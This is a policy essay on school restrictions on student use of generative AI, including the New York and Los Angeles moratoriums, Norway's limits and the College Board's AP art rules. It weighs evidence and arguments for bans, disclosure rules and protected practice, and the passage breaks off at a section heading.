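Most American authorities advise schools on AI instead of forbidding it. At least 37 states have official guidance that schools can use as a model, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts, now restrict AI much more, and both have restricted it before.

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks after its release. New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. The bans didn't last. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August.

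In March 2026, New York City published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The city had not yet written its advice on homework, academic integrity and cognitive offloading, which it listed as "under development", according to Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026). These topics matter most for skill formation. After parents protested, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted the draft "missed the mark", and the city shelved it.

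On 2 September 2026, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium instead. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), pupils may not use generative AI software in school from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when they are about 13. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two thirds of the total. The city also bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, in every grade.

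The city exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, tools that students learning English need, and career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or to decide which students move up a year.

New York City Public Schools gives high school students limited access to AI. All of them take two 45-minute lessons about AI, and up to 50,000 can join one of five pilots. Each pilot class must have a trained teacher present, and no school can have more than five classes. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists the time allowed for each tool. Students may use Edia, which coaches them through maths problems and asks them to explain their reasoning, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. The limit for Quill, which supports close reading, is 15 minutes.

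Skill formation was only one of the reasons city officials gave. Mamdani said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The school system told families that generative AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do, and that it can interfere with human contact and hands-on learning. The city chose its high school pilots partly because they leave the thinking to the student, but for younger pupils it bars tools that give hints as well as those that give answers.

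Los Angeles went further on the same day, barring all its students, an estimated 378,000 according to The LA Local, from using generative AI on district devices. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking lessons in digital citizenship and reviewing the district's responsible use policy, K-12 Dive reports.

Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators in the Los Angeles school district imposed the moratorium on their own authority, surprising the school board. They acted in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time. The district said it would keep the restriction while it reviewed how AI is used in teaching and what safeguards it needs. Teachers may still use AI. The district has no rule yet for students' own devices, though it can track what students do on them while logged in to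 a school account.

Elsewhere, campaigners want longer bans. In Chicago, a nonprofit group asked candidates for the school board to pledge support for a three-year ban that would cover teachers as well as students, according to Koumpilova (2026), in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?*

In June 2026, Norway set national limits on generative AI in schools. From late August, children aged 6 to 13 may not use the tools in school, and those aged 14 to 16 may use them only under a teacher's supervision (Stan, 2026, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*). The rule for younger children is slightly looser than a full ban. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) calls it a "near ban", and Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI* describes guidelines under which the seven youngest grades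 should "generally" not have access.

Norway's reasons are the most directly about skill. Education minister Kari Nessa Nordtun said, "Before pupils start using AI, they must learn to read, write and calculate." Kelly and Burkell made the same point about calculators, which seem to do little harm to pupils who already know arithmetic. In a letter to Norway's parliament, Nordtun added that young pupils are still learning to concentrate, think critically and form their own ideas. She argued that local authorities would struggle to deal with this alone.

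Denmark leaves more to its schools. It recommends that teachers use generative AI only when it suits the educational purpose, discuss with pupils when they may use it in each subject, and tell parents about the school's approach. According to Eurydice, the European information network on education systems, each school's board approves its own teaching resources. The Danish Ministry of Children and Education reminds schools that they usually need a data agreement before pupils can use an outside tool.

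Japan's 2023 guidelines call for special caution with children under 13 and treat AI-generated schoolwork as cheating, while the United Arab Emirates is making AI compulsory in schools, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. In schools, the European Union's general AI law regulates software that grades pupils but not software that does their homework (Stan 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*).

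### Reporting the use of AI

Other institutions let students use AI if they report it, but they differ on how much students have to write down and who reads it.

In its *Position Statement on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and AI-generated Imagery* (2024), the National Art Education Association, an American professional body for art teachers, considers generating an image without proper attribution a breach of academic integrity akin to plagiarism. The statement doesn't specify how students should word the attribution or whom they should tell. The association also wants students to generate images derived from public domain or Creative Commons work, but students usually can't tell which pictures an image generator was trained on, so in practice they can name the tool but not the artists.

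University of the Arts London (UAL), whose students took part in Arts SU's focus groups, gives more practical guidance in its *Student guide to generative AI*. The guide asks students to keep track of which tools they used, what each contributed, and when their own thinking guided the work. They should give references where appropriate and must not present AI-generated content as their own.

UAL sets no standard form for this record. Students have to follow each unit's rules and ask a tutor if unsure, so the same student may need to disclose different things in different units. UAL also gives students questions to ask themselves afterwards, such as which skills they developed through active work and whether AI limited their thinking. These questions address learning more directly than a citation does, but students can answer them privately and nobody has to check the answers.

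One school's *AI Policy* requires students in a research course to begin every assignment with a statement in which they name the AI system, describe what they used it for, list their prompts and explain what they did with the output. The prompts can help a teacher distinguish a student who asked "which of my sources disagree?" from one who asked for a finished literature review, when both might otherwise write "I used ChatGPT for research".

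In *Creative fidelity*, Barrow recommends something similar for design classes in England. Students would save their prompts with their sketches and note which decisions they made and what the AI generated. Barrow also wants them to settle on a design before they open the tool, because an image generator may "correct" a drawing. A student who deliberately designs a lopsided lamp may get back a symmetrical one, and she is more likely to notice if she wrote down her intention first.

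The College Board has some of the most detailed disclosure rules for young artists. It runs Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of college-level courses and exams for high school students. AP Art and Design students submit a portfolio instead of sitting a written exam. The College Board's *AP Art and Design Portfolio Policies* requires them to cite any source their work draws on, using 200 characters or fewer. One example citation reads "AI-generated reference image: Midjourney, prompt by student, 2026, used for ideation only".

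Students must also report AI use in the parts of the online form on their processes and digital tools. This includes AI tools that generate nothing, such as those that help with colour correction. The College Board may cancel the score of a student who breaks the AI policy.

Disclosing AI use does little by itself to protect practice. A student who generates a whole figure and cites it correctly has been honest but has not practised drawing. Disclosure helps only if a teacher reads it and responds, for example by setting more hand studies for a student who keeps asking the AI for hands. Students also have a reason to leave things out if they expect disclosure to lower their marks.

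### Parts the student must do alone

A rule can protect practice more directly by reserving certain stages of the work for the student. The College Board recently replaced its total ban on generative AI in art with this kind of rule.

The College Board's *2025-26 Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Tools and Other Services* "categorically prohibited" AI tools "at any stage of the creative process" for AP Art and Design. Taken literally, that would forbid an AI colour-correction tool as well as an image generator. But the College Board's *About the AP Art and Design Program* banned only "generative" AI tools.

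The College Board's *AP Art and Design Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2026) details the new policy for 2026–27 portfolios. A portfolio has two main sections. The Sustained Investigation documents how a student explored a question through practice, experiments and revision, and the Selected Works are finished pieces.

| Part of the work | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and ideas | No AI | Generative AI allowed, with citation |
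| Practice, experiments and revision | No AI | Generative AI allowed, with citation |
| Process images in the Sustained Investigation | No AI | AI images allowed if the student labels them as not her own work |
| Finished Selected Works | No AI | No generative AI; editing tools that generate nothing allowed, with citation |

So the ban on generative AI in finished work remains, and the change applies to everything that comes before it. The College Board also specifies that students may not use an AI image as the main image or "compositional foundation" of a final piece, use generative features to add or alter anything in it, or use AI to simulate artistic skill.

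The College Board also requires students to transform their sources, meaning that their own decisions must produce something clearly new. Tracing, recolouring or redrawing a source isn't enough. A student who generates a picture of a dragon with AI and copies it in pencil would break the rule if she submitted the copy as a Selected Work, even though she drew every line. She could include it in her Sustained Investigation as practice, with a citation. This resembles the Chinese art teacher's approach of letting students who draw poorly copy AI images to train basic skills.

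The guide is inconsistent about AI images in final work. Several of its checklists require them to be "clearly and observably transformed if submitted as final work", which implies that a transformed AI image could appear in a finished piece. But the list of unacceptable uses bars generative AI from creating any visual content in final work, and the checklist on AI imagery has students confirm that none appears there. Following the stricter rule is safer, because a student could lose her score over a collage that one checklist seems to allow.

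The new policy protects students' drawing and painting skills better than their ability to come up with ideas. A student may ask a chatbot for concepts and an image generator for possible compositions, as long as she doesn't build the final piece on one of them. The NAEA warns that relying too much on AI images may stop students from practising "the skill of ideation". The College Board says that AI may support idea development, but it would be hard to tell from a finished painting whose idea it was.

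Two other AP courses, Seminar and Research, use conversations to check that students do their own thinking. Their rules for 2025–26 let students use AI to explore topics, make a first search for sources, check their understanding of a difficult text, and correct grammar and tone. Students must read the sources and analyse the evidence themselves. AP Seminar students have short conversations with their teacher while they research and, for one of the essays, again when they outline their argument. AP Research students have progress meetings and keep a portfolio on their process.

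A student who fails to complete these checkpoints scores 0 on the task. The teacher must also affirm that the work seems authentic. In AP Seminar, the whole team scores 0 on the group presentation if one member breaks the AI rules. That gives students a reason to watch each other, but also to keep quiet about a teammate who cheated.

In AP Computer Science Principles, students may use AI to help them write and debug code, but they have to explain that code in the end-of-course exam. This rule is the easiest to enforce because the exam tests whether students can explain the code, regardless of who typed it.

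The new art policy includes no compulsory conversations, although a conversation about why a student moved a figure is harder to fake than a sketch. Students should submit evidence of their process "where possible", such as sketches, drafts and screenshots, and keep it in case the College Board asks.

Art colleges often set different rules for each department. At the College for Creative Studies in Detroit, Studio Art and Craft does not currently use AI as a teaching tool, according to the college's *AI Guidelines* for 2026–27. The Color and Materials department uses AI to generate text, images and materials "as a baseline for discovery", and sends concerns about AI replacing original work to academic review, according to its own *AI Guidelines*. Separate rules make sense if the two departments teach different skills, though students who take courses in both need to read both sets.

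Some design schools focus on responsibility for the finished work. PRINT's *What Does a Thoughtful AI Policy Look Like in Design Education?* describes a policy that holds students and staff responsible for the quality and honesty of their work, including anything AI helped them produce. The same is true for professional designers, but a beginner can be fully accountable for a poster without having learned how to make one.

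### The right to do without AI

The College Board states that AI use is "optional and not mandatory" in AP Seminar, AP Research and AP African American Studies. Its new art guide omits that statement but doesn't require students to use AI.

Students can refuse AI with little difficulty in courses like AP Seminar, where the permitted uses are small. They can search a library database and ask a teacher about a confusing paragraph instead. Refusing is harder in courses where students use AI for more of the work. In New York, career courses may require certain AI tools under a teacher's supervision, and the animation professor in Maryland required students to use AI.

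UAL encourages students to consider working without AI, even when it is "available or expected". It gives reasons such as building a skill, avoiding bias and reducing environmental harm. But it doesn't promise that students who refuse to use AI will be marked on equal terms, and the word "expected" suggests that some tutors will want students to use it.

An equal alternative for a student who refuses to use AI has to train the same skill, so the teacher first has to decide what the exercise is for. If the aim is to compare several compositions, the student can do that with pencil thumbnails. If the aim is to learn to direct an image generator, there is no equivalent without AI, and the college should say so before students enrol.

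One of the architecture students in *Gen-AI-tecture* could compare about twice as many room layouts with AI as without it. If a brief asks for six finished layouts in a week, students effectively have to use AI, even if the rules make it optional. The teacher could ask everyone for three, or accept rough sketches from students who draw by hand.

Marking the development of an idea, or how well a student explains her choices, would be fairer than marking polish. Laypeople gained the most from AI in the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled, so a beginner who refuses it will probably produce work that looks worse than her classmates', and a teacher who marks polish will penalise her for practising. The Hungarian course that gave ChatGPT to only one group tried adjusting the points, but students still complained.

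If half the class can get instant feedback from a chatbot, the others need comparable help from a teacher or classmate. Students who use AI need the same tools as each other, or those who can pay will have an advantage. UAL's approved tools, which include Microsoft Copilot and Adobe Firefly, could help provide equal access.

### One assignment under four rules

Suppose a teacher gives 25 students, aged 16 and 17, four weeks to illustrate a scene from a short story in which a woman hauls a fishing net into a boat during a storm. The aim is to learn to draw a convincing figure at work. The table shows what each kind of rule could mean at each stage. The column on reserved stages follows the new AP policy and adds a conversation with the teacher, taken from AP Seminar.

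| Stage | Ban | Disclosure | Reserved stages | Optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: references and small composition sketches | Students use photos, books and their own sketches | Students may generate ideas or whole compositions, and save the prompts | Students may explore ideas with AI, but devise the final composition themselves | Students choose AI or a picture library; everyone hands in four sketches |
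| Week 2: figure studies | Students draw a classmate pulling on a rope | Students may generate the studies if they say so | Students draw the studies, may ask AI for a critique, and discuss their choices with the teacher | Students get a critique from AI or from the teacher |
| Week 3: final drawing | No AI | Students may generate parts of the picture and list them | No generative AI | Students who use AI and those who don't get the same time and face the same limits |
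| Week 4: colour and hand-in | Students confirm that they used no AI | Students hand in a statement of tools, prompts and generated parts | Students may correct colour but not generate anything, and cite every AI tool | The teacher marks everyone on the same criteria |

One student, Nadia, is bad at drawing hands, and her picture depends on two hands gripping a rope. Under the AI ban she has to struggle with them, which is good practice if the teacher notices and helps. But if she takes the drawing home, she can generate a pair of hands on her phone and copy them, and the teacher will probably never know.

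Under the disclosure rule, Nadia can have AI add the hands in week 3 and report it. The teacher then has to decide how many marks a good picture with generated hands deserves. Even if he gets that right, Nadia won't have improved at drawing hands.

The reserved stages help her most. She can generate a reference in week 1, notice in week 2 that the AI put the thumb on the wrong side, and draw the hands herself in week 3. The teacher will also need to explain that she can't base the whole picture on the AI's composition. She may find this the most confusing rule, since she would draw every line herself either way.

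The optional-use rule matters more to Nadia's classmate Tom, who objects to image generators because of how companies trained them. He needs a critique in week 2 that is as useful as the one Nadia gets from a chatbot. The rule doesn't tell Nadia which parts to draw herself, so the teacher would have to combine it with limits on reliance.

The conversations take the most time. Five minutes with each of 25 students adds up to just over two hours, and two rounds take more than four. The teacher could save time by talking to small groups, but quieter students might then let others answer for them.

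Whatever the rule, the teacher could also ask everyone to spend 20 minutes of a lesson in week 4 drawing a classmate pulling on a rope, without AI. If he had set the same exercise in week 1, he could compare the two drawings and see whether Nadia had got better at drawing hands. The comparison wouldn't show which rule works best, but he would learn more about her skill from it than from the finished illustration.

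### Whether students obey the rules

There is some evidence on whether students obey AI rules, and most of it is discouraging. Los Angeles uses software to block generative AI on student laptops and tablets, according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Such a block doesn't cover students' phones. Common Sense Media's figures imply that about a quarter of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have got around a block by switching to their own device.

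Blocking AI on school devices is also hard. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls it "very difficult" to ban a technology that companies are building into a wide range of digital tools. A district can easily block ChatGPT's website, but a word processor or search engine may have its own AI. Eight days before New York's school year began, it was still unclear which tools the city's ban would affect, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The teachers' union said the city should get assurances from software companies instead of expecting schools to work out whether products fit the policy.

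Shen and Tamkin found in their trial runs that adults disobey such rules too, even when little is at stake. In the ALEKS placement tests, students sped through word problems only when nobody was watching. Supervision seems to work much better than instructions, but few schools can supervise homework or a month of drawing.

A College Board guide reproduces an image from a 2026 AP Drawing portfolio. The student had generated it with AI and digitally placed it on a sketchbook page so that it looked hand-drawn. AI was still banned at every stage when students submitted those portfolios. The College Board caught this case, and one case can't show how many students cheat, but it does show that a picture of a sketchbook page is weak evidence that anyone drew the image by hand.

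Disclosure rules are even harder to check, because students who hide their AI use and students who don't use AI both disclose nothing. Detectors often make mistakes. Surveys don't establish how often students break the rules either, because students report far more copying by their peers than by themselves. Schools can punish the students they do catch. The Decoder reports that a US court ruled in 2024 that schools may penalise unauthorised use of AI.

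### Whether the rules improve learning

No trial seems to have randomly assigned classes to a ban, a disclosure rule, stages reserved for unaided work or optional use and then tested students without AI. Trials of chatbots provide only indirect evidence about these rules. In Turkey, pupils with only notes and a textbook did better in the exam than those with an unrestricted chatbot, so a ban that pupils obeyed would have prevented that loss. In Sierra Leone, pupils who used Gemini in teacher-led lessons made gains that a ban would have prevented.

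Rules that reserve the important part of the work for the student have the best indirect support. Among the experiments Contractor and Reyes found, most of those that pushed learners to use AI as a helper raised later test scores. But the software or the researchers usually did the pushing, and a rule in a student handbook may have much less effect.

The bans also mostly affect time in school, where teachers can already see what pupils are doing. Copying is easier at home. If New York's younger pupils stop using AI tutors in class but still paste homework into ChatGPT at home, the moratorium could remove some of the better uses and leave the worse ones. How many pupils do this is unknown. The limits on screen time and the lessons on AI might change habits at home a little, but nobody has tested that.

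New York City may produce some evidence. In April 2027, a coalition of students, parents, teachers and other experts will report on the future of technology in its classrooms. The city says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school pilots. It reviews software for privacy and security and has promised to add instructional effectiveness to the review.

The pilots' effect will be hard to measure because schools apply to join and the city decides case by case. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers or better equipment, so their students might do better anyway. If too many suitable schools apply for the capped number of places, the city could choose among them by lottery, then give students at the chosen and rejected schools the same test without AI at the end of the year.

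The lottery would need to run long enough to produce useful results. At 20 minutes a week, a student would use Edia for about 12 hours over a 36-week school year, the same total as students in the Sierra Leone trial had over eight weeks. A report in April could cover only part of the school year. It also could not show the effects of the moratorium itself, because that began for every pupil up to eighth grade at once.

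## The arguments for and against limiting use

People who want limits on AI in education propose three kinds of limit. Some want students to stop using it until somebody shows that it helps (a pause). Others want children to learn the foundations of a skill before they use AI for it (foundations first). A third group would let students use it for anything except the part of a task that trains the skill (protected practice).

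### Three proposals

The best-known call for a pause comes from Fairplay, a child advocacy nonprofit in Boston. Its *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asks for five years without student-facing generative AI, from preschool through high school. After that, schools could use only products shown to improve learning without cognitive offloading and to have "absolute safety", a standard that ordinary school materials and equipment could not meet. Fortune (2026) reports that the coalition wants a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing during the pause.

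Some teachers' unions also want to pause the use of AI in schools. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand its risks (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, 2026). Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers, calls for a statewide moratorium in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026). He would lift it once the state passes a law on teacher training, privacy and the replacement of teachers, so it could end without evidence that AI helps students learn.

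A pause makes sense if AI could do serious harm, its benefits are unproven, and students lose little by waiting. The Stanford review partly supports a pause, because neither way of using AI helped consistently, but the Sierra Leone trial counts against one. Fairplay also overstates its case. It claims that students who study with chatbots do worse than their peers even when the chatbot withholds answers, but the Turkish pupils who got hints did about as well as those without AI. Fairplay also relies on the weak brain-recording study.

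The American Federation of Teachers, the national union to which Freitas's federation belongs, wants students to learn foundational skills before they use AI. *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026), by the union's president, proposes no student-facing AI in elementary schools and only supervised use after that. Weingarten says she is not calling for a ban. Norway and New York City have adopted versions of this approach. Mayor Mamdani explained it by saying that a six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely but a 16-year-old can learn (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

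The comparison between AI and a stove has a weakness. A 16-year-old is ready to cook because of coordination and judgment that come with age, but she is ready to use AI on an essay only if she has written essays. A 16-year-old starting Spanish is as much a beginner as a child is. If applied consistently, the rule that people should learn the foundations first would depend on their experience with each skill, so it would also cover an adult in her first drawing class.

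The case for a foundations-first approach also depends on whether people who already have a skill can use AI without losing it, and the evidence is mixed. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from AI, but in the chess trial, advanced players relied on the tips as much as beginners did. *Why My Students Shouldn't Use AI Either* (Schultz, 2025) cites a preliminary study in which doctors who had used AI and then stopped were worse at diagnosis than before they started using it. In the ALEKS logs, the signs of copying were clearest among high school and college students, who would be allowed to use AI under a foundations-first approach.

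Schultz, who teaches philosophy at Michigan State University, wants students to practice the skills he teaches. His students tell him that they write their own drafts and then have AI make them more professional. He objects because editing a paper for logic and word choice is one of those skills. Adam Davidson-Harden, a secondary teacher in Ontario writing for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, won't accept a machine doing work he will grade, but is "all for" assistive technology for students who need it. The College Board's new rules for art portfolios follow similar reasoning.

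Protected practice has the best support from experiments, but it depends on teachers knowing which part of the task builds the skill. In the word puzzle experiment, clues replaced that part and did more harm than finished answers did. Teachers may also end up protecting the whole task. Schultz thinks almost every use of AI undermines a skill he teaches, so he bans it entirely.

The proposals give different answers in ordinary cases.

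| Case | Pause | Foundations first | Protected practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old reads aloud to an AI reading tutor | No | No | Yes, if the child does the reading |
| A 15-year-old asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis in class | No | Yes, with a teacher present | Yes, unless the lesson is about reading a textbook |
| A 17-year-old has AI polish her history essay | No | Yes, if she can already edit | No, if the teacher is training her to write |
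| A 20-year-old art student generates the background of a poster | Outside its scope, which ends with high school | Yes, if she can already draw one | Yes for a lettering exercise, no for a composition exercise |

### The case for limits

#### Lost practice may be hard to recover

School subjects build on each other, and a pupil who never got used to fractions will struggle in every algebra lesson that assumes them. Adults can learn what they missed, but they have jobs and no teacher setting them regular practice. A school that limits AI loses some convenience and perhaps some good tutoring if AI is harmless, whereas a school that allows it may leave a whole year group with weaker skills if it is harmful.

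In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) describe some students in Friedler's third-year computer science course who stared at blank screens, unsure how to begin. They had got through introductory programming with AI's help, but the AI of the time couldn't do the harder assignments. Computer science teachers call this the "junior-year wall".

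This is one teacher's observation, and some students got stuck in third-year courses before ChatGPT. A larger problem with the example is that AI has become better at programming. A student who would have got stuck in 2025 may now have AI do the third-year assignments too, and not discover what she can't do until a job interview, if ever.

Opponents of limits reply that schools revisit the same skills for years, so children have time to catch up. No experiment has followed children for long enough to show which side is right. Concern about lost early learning is also a reason not to limit use, since a six-year-old who misses out on good help with reading can't easily make that up either.

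#### Willpower is a poor safeguard

Many opponents of bans want students to learn to use AI responsibly. In *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, Ross (2026), who advises schools on AI, compares the problem of AI in schools to his heart disease. After surgery he couldn't remove cholesterol from the world, so he changed his habits. He thinks schools should likewise teach students when not to use AI.

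But Ross had just had three stents put in, which is a strong reason to exercise, and many heart patients still don't. A 15-year-old who copies a worksheet gets no such warning. Brake, whose cookie story was about willpower, also wants teachers to look at students' surroundings, such as a word processor that may offer to write their essays for them.

In *Why We're Not Using AI in This Course, Despite Its Obvious Benefits* (2025), the philosopher Patrick Lin quotes the psychologist Angela Duckworth, who thinks students need teachers to get them to do hard things now that will benefit them later. If she is right, a teacher's rule limiting AI use helps students do what many of them already want to do. The chess players who wanted no tips in future seem to have been in this position.

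Ross's reply is still partly persuasive, because students who avoid AI only to follow a rule will leave school without having practised avoiding it by choice. Gradually loosening the rules as students get older would address this better than either a ban until 18 or no rule at all.

#### One student's use puts pressure on the rest

Lin points out that many courses grade on a curve, so a student who has AI write an essay lowers the grades of classmates who wrote their own. To use made-up numbers, a student who values what she learns from writing an essay at 2, and moving up or down the class ranking at 3, would feel pressure to use AI because her ranking matters more to her than the learning.

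| | Her classmates write their own essays | Her classmates use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She writes her own | 2 | −1 |
| She uses AI | 3 | 0 |

If each student in a class is better off using AI whatever her classmates do, they will all use it. Their ranking will stay the same, but each will end up worse off than if nobody had used it. Every student could therefore sensibly vote for a ban that applied to the whole class, including those who would use AI without one.

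Parents also feel pressure to keep up. Davidson-Harden describes one who was considering encouraging a child to use AI on university application materials because the competition is so strong. Schultz wants his class to be a refuge for students who use AI mainly because they fear being left behind.

The best argument against a ban also comes from the table. If a ban stops only the honest students, they end up with −1. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, let his class take a midterm at home after a traumatic incident on campus. The average was 96%, compared with about 70% in earlier years, so a student who honestly scored 70 would have been far behind. Serrano moved the final exam to a supervised room. About a third of the class didn't turn up, and the rest averaged 48%.

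The gap between 96% and 48% is strong evidence that many students had help at home. It is much weaker evidence that AI had made them worse at economics, because the final may have been harder and the events on campus may have disrupted their studies. Serrano's supervised final helped the honest students more than a rule against using AI at home could have.

#### Artists need a hand and a taste of their own

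*Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools* (Farfan, 2026) reports that nearly 500 artists, writers and actors signed a letter in June 2026 asking New York City for a two-year moratorium on AI in schools. One of them, the performance artist Sylvain Souklaye, has explored AI in his own work but doesn't want it in his daughter's preschool. "There is no learning without failing," he said. Other signatories objected to companies training AI on artists' work without consent, which is a separate issue from learning.

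Souklaye's position is consistent if directing a tool takes skills that people acquire by working without it. An illustrator who has drawn many shoulders can quickly see that a generated one is wrong and knows how she wants it to look. A beginner who starts with the generator may accept the faulty shoulder, and may also accept the style the generator produces because she hasn't formed her own taste. The teenagers who wanted richer music but couldn't say what to change had a similar problem.

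Someone could reply that people can also develop taste by looking at art. Film critics often have excellent taste but can't direct. The professional artists in the prompt-writing study had only a small advantage over laypeople, which suggests that skill at making art by hand isn't essential for getting a decent picture. Getting a specific picture is harder, and a beginner may not have one in mind yet.

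### The case against limits

#### Students will use AI at home anyway

The most common objection to limits is that students will use AI anyway. In a letter titled *Yes, schools should allow students to use AI*, Thatcher (2026), a student in California, argues that a ban won't stop home use and that fair rules would do more good. She suggests allowing AI for brainstorming, or for research with a teacher's permission. A New York teacher quoted in Education Week (2026) says their students worry about AI's effects on them and on the environment, "but they still use it".

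Supporters of a pause partly concede this. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a sample policy for school districts, covers only the AI that schools approve and leaves students' unapproved use to the school handbook. It would therefore do nothing about students who use unapproved AI for homework at home.

A school can still restrict AI use during the six-hour school day, and it doesn't have to provide AI tools. Requiring AI at school also makes it harder for parents to limit its use at home. These are reasonable arguments for a classroom rule, but such a rule wouldn't stop students from using AI on homework.

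#### A ban takes good tutoring from those without private help

*Beyond the Screen*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes US bills that would keep minors off AI chatbots. R Street argues that a ban would mostly affect pupils in poor and rural schools, because wealthy families will always find private help for their children. A pupil whose parents can't explain algebra or pay a tutor may have nobody else to ask in the evening.

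Friedler and Turner Lee take the opposite view of fairness. They point out that wealthy schools in Silicon Valley restricted phones early, and they want poorer pupils to have the same protection. Fairplay fears that well-funded schools will have human teachers while other schools rely on AI tutors.

The evidence on tutoring only weakly supports R Street's position. According to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, the strongest results come from AI that helps human tutors, and New York's moratorium on student-facing tools need not prevent that use. In two randomised trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Those students would have lost almost nothing under a ban. The few who use an AI tutor well would lose more, and R Street is right that some of them have no alternative.

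In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, former Google executive Casap gives a stronger example. New Mexico uses software called Amira, which listens to children aged five to eight read aloud and flags where they stumble. It marked 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates. The previous computer-based test had marked 45%, and Casap thinks many of those children were simply still learning English.

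A figure close to the national estimate doesn't prove that Amira picked out the right children, or that they read better afterwards. Parents have also objected to what might happen to the voice recordings, and two districts paused the software for that reason. Still, the child does all the reading while Amira listens, so the argument for protecting practice doesn't apply to it. Casap writes that New York's policy is aimed at generative tools such as chatbots, and that Amira isn't one. But asked by a reporter at the press conference, a senior adviser to the mayor said the city would turn off the AI in Amira too. A rule about "AI" can easily cover both reading tests and essay writers, even though they have opposite effects on practice.

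#### Disabled students lose support

R Street argues that the effort of decoding print makes it harder for a student with dyslexia to get to the ideas in a text. AI that reads the page aloud leaves the thinking to her. AI can also break an assignment into steps for a student with ADHD, caption a lesson for a deaf student and describe a diagram to a blind one.

Nearly everyone who wants limits accepts exceptions for students who need extra support. Fairplay's model policy allows AI that a student's legally required support plan includes, or that a healthcare provider declares necessary in writing. New York exempts students with disabilities and those learning English. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) cites such exemptions as evidence that schools can slow down without losing the best uses of AI.

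However, the exceptions for disabled students require a formal support plan. A child with undiagnosed dyslexia has no plan, and a family that can't get an appointment with a specialist may wait a long time for one. The exceptions therefore give the most help to disabled students whose parents know how to get a plan. A student with an exception may also feel singled out if she is the only one in the room using AI.

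R Street's own list mixes support with substitution. Reading a history chapter aloud to a dyslexic student supports her, but reading to her in a lesson where she is learning to decode words takes away the practice. R Street also praises AI that summarises complex texts for these students. A summary removes some of the thinking as well as the decoding, and dyslexic students need to practise following a long argument as much as anyone else.

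#### Judging AI's output is itself a skill

Students will encounter AI at work, and those who have never caught it making a mistake may trust it too much. Lin, who bans it from his course, acknowledges that graduates who can't handle AI may be at a disadvantage.

Sparrow and Flenady would teach AI use in separate study skills units. They also doubt that people can be relied on to check AI's work. When a computer is usually right, its users stop checking, and watching a machine for rare errors is often harder than doing the job. Friedler and Turner Lee make one exception to their ban, for classes about AI itself, where students would learn when it works and when it doesn't.

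A separate unit on AI can teach students how chatbots make things up, but it probably can't teach them to notice a wrong date in an essay on the French Revolution, because that requires knowing the history. This is a reason to teach some checking within each subject, once students know enough to find errors. A history teacher could hand out an AI essay containing five errors and ask the class to find them without a computer. Students wouldn't need chatbot accounts, so even a school that has paused AI use could do this.

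#### Older students and artists may choose their own methods

A 20-year-old who pays for art school may want to direct image generators and have no interest in drawing hands. It is her career, and her tutors could be wrong about what it will require. Lin accepts part of this argument. He prohibits AI and penalises its use severely, but tells his students that using it will ultimately be their own decision.

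A college can respect a student's choice to use image generators instead of learning to draw and still refuse to pass her in figure drawing. By passing her, the college would tell employers and other colleges that she can draw, and her consent wouldn't justify saying so if it weren't true. This argument supports limiting AI use in graded work, but not in what she makes in her own time. It also gives colleges a reason to offer courses in directing image generators, as some do, and to be honest about which skills those courses teach.

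The argument for free choice is much weaker for children. R Street wants to leave the choice to families, but the child bears the loss if a parent chooses badly. A ten-year-old who gives up drawing also loses some of the choices she would have had at 20.

### Which skills are still worth forming

These arguments all depend on the skills being worth having, but AI keeps getting better at essays, code and pictures. If it soon does all three better than nearly everyone, teachers will need a reason to make children spend years learning them. The usual reasons are that the skills will earn money, that people need them to check AI's work, and that they are worth having for their own sake. AI progress affects each reason differently.

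#### Skills for pay

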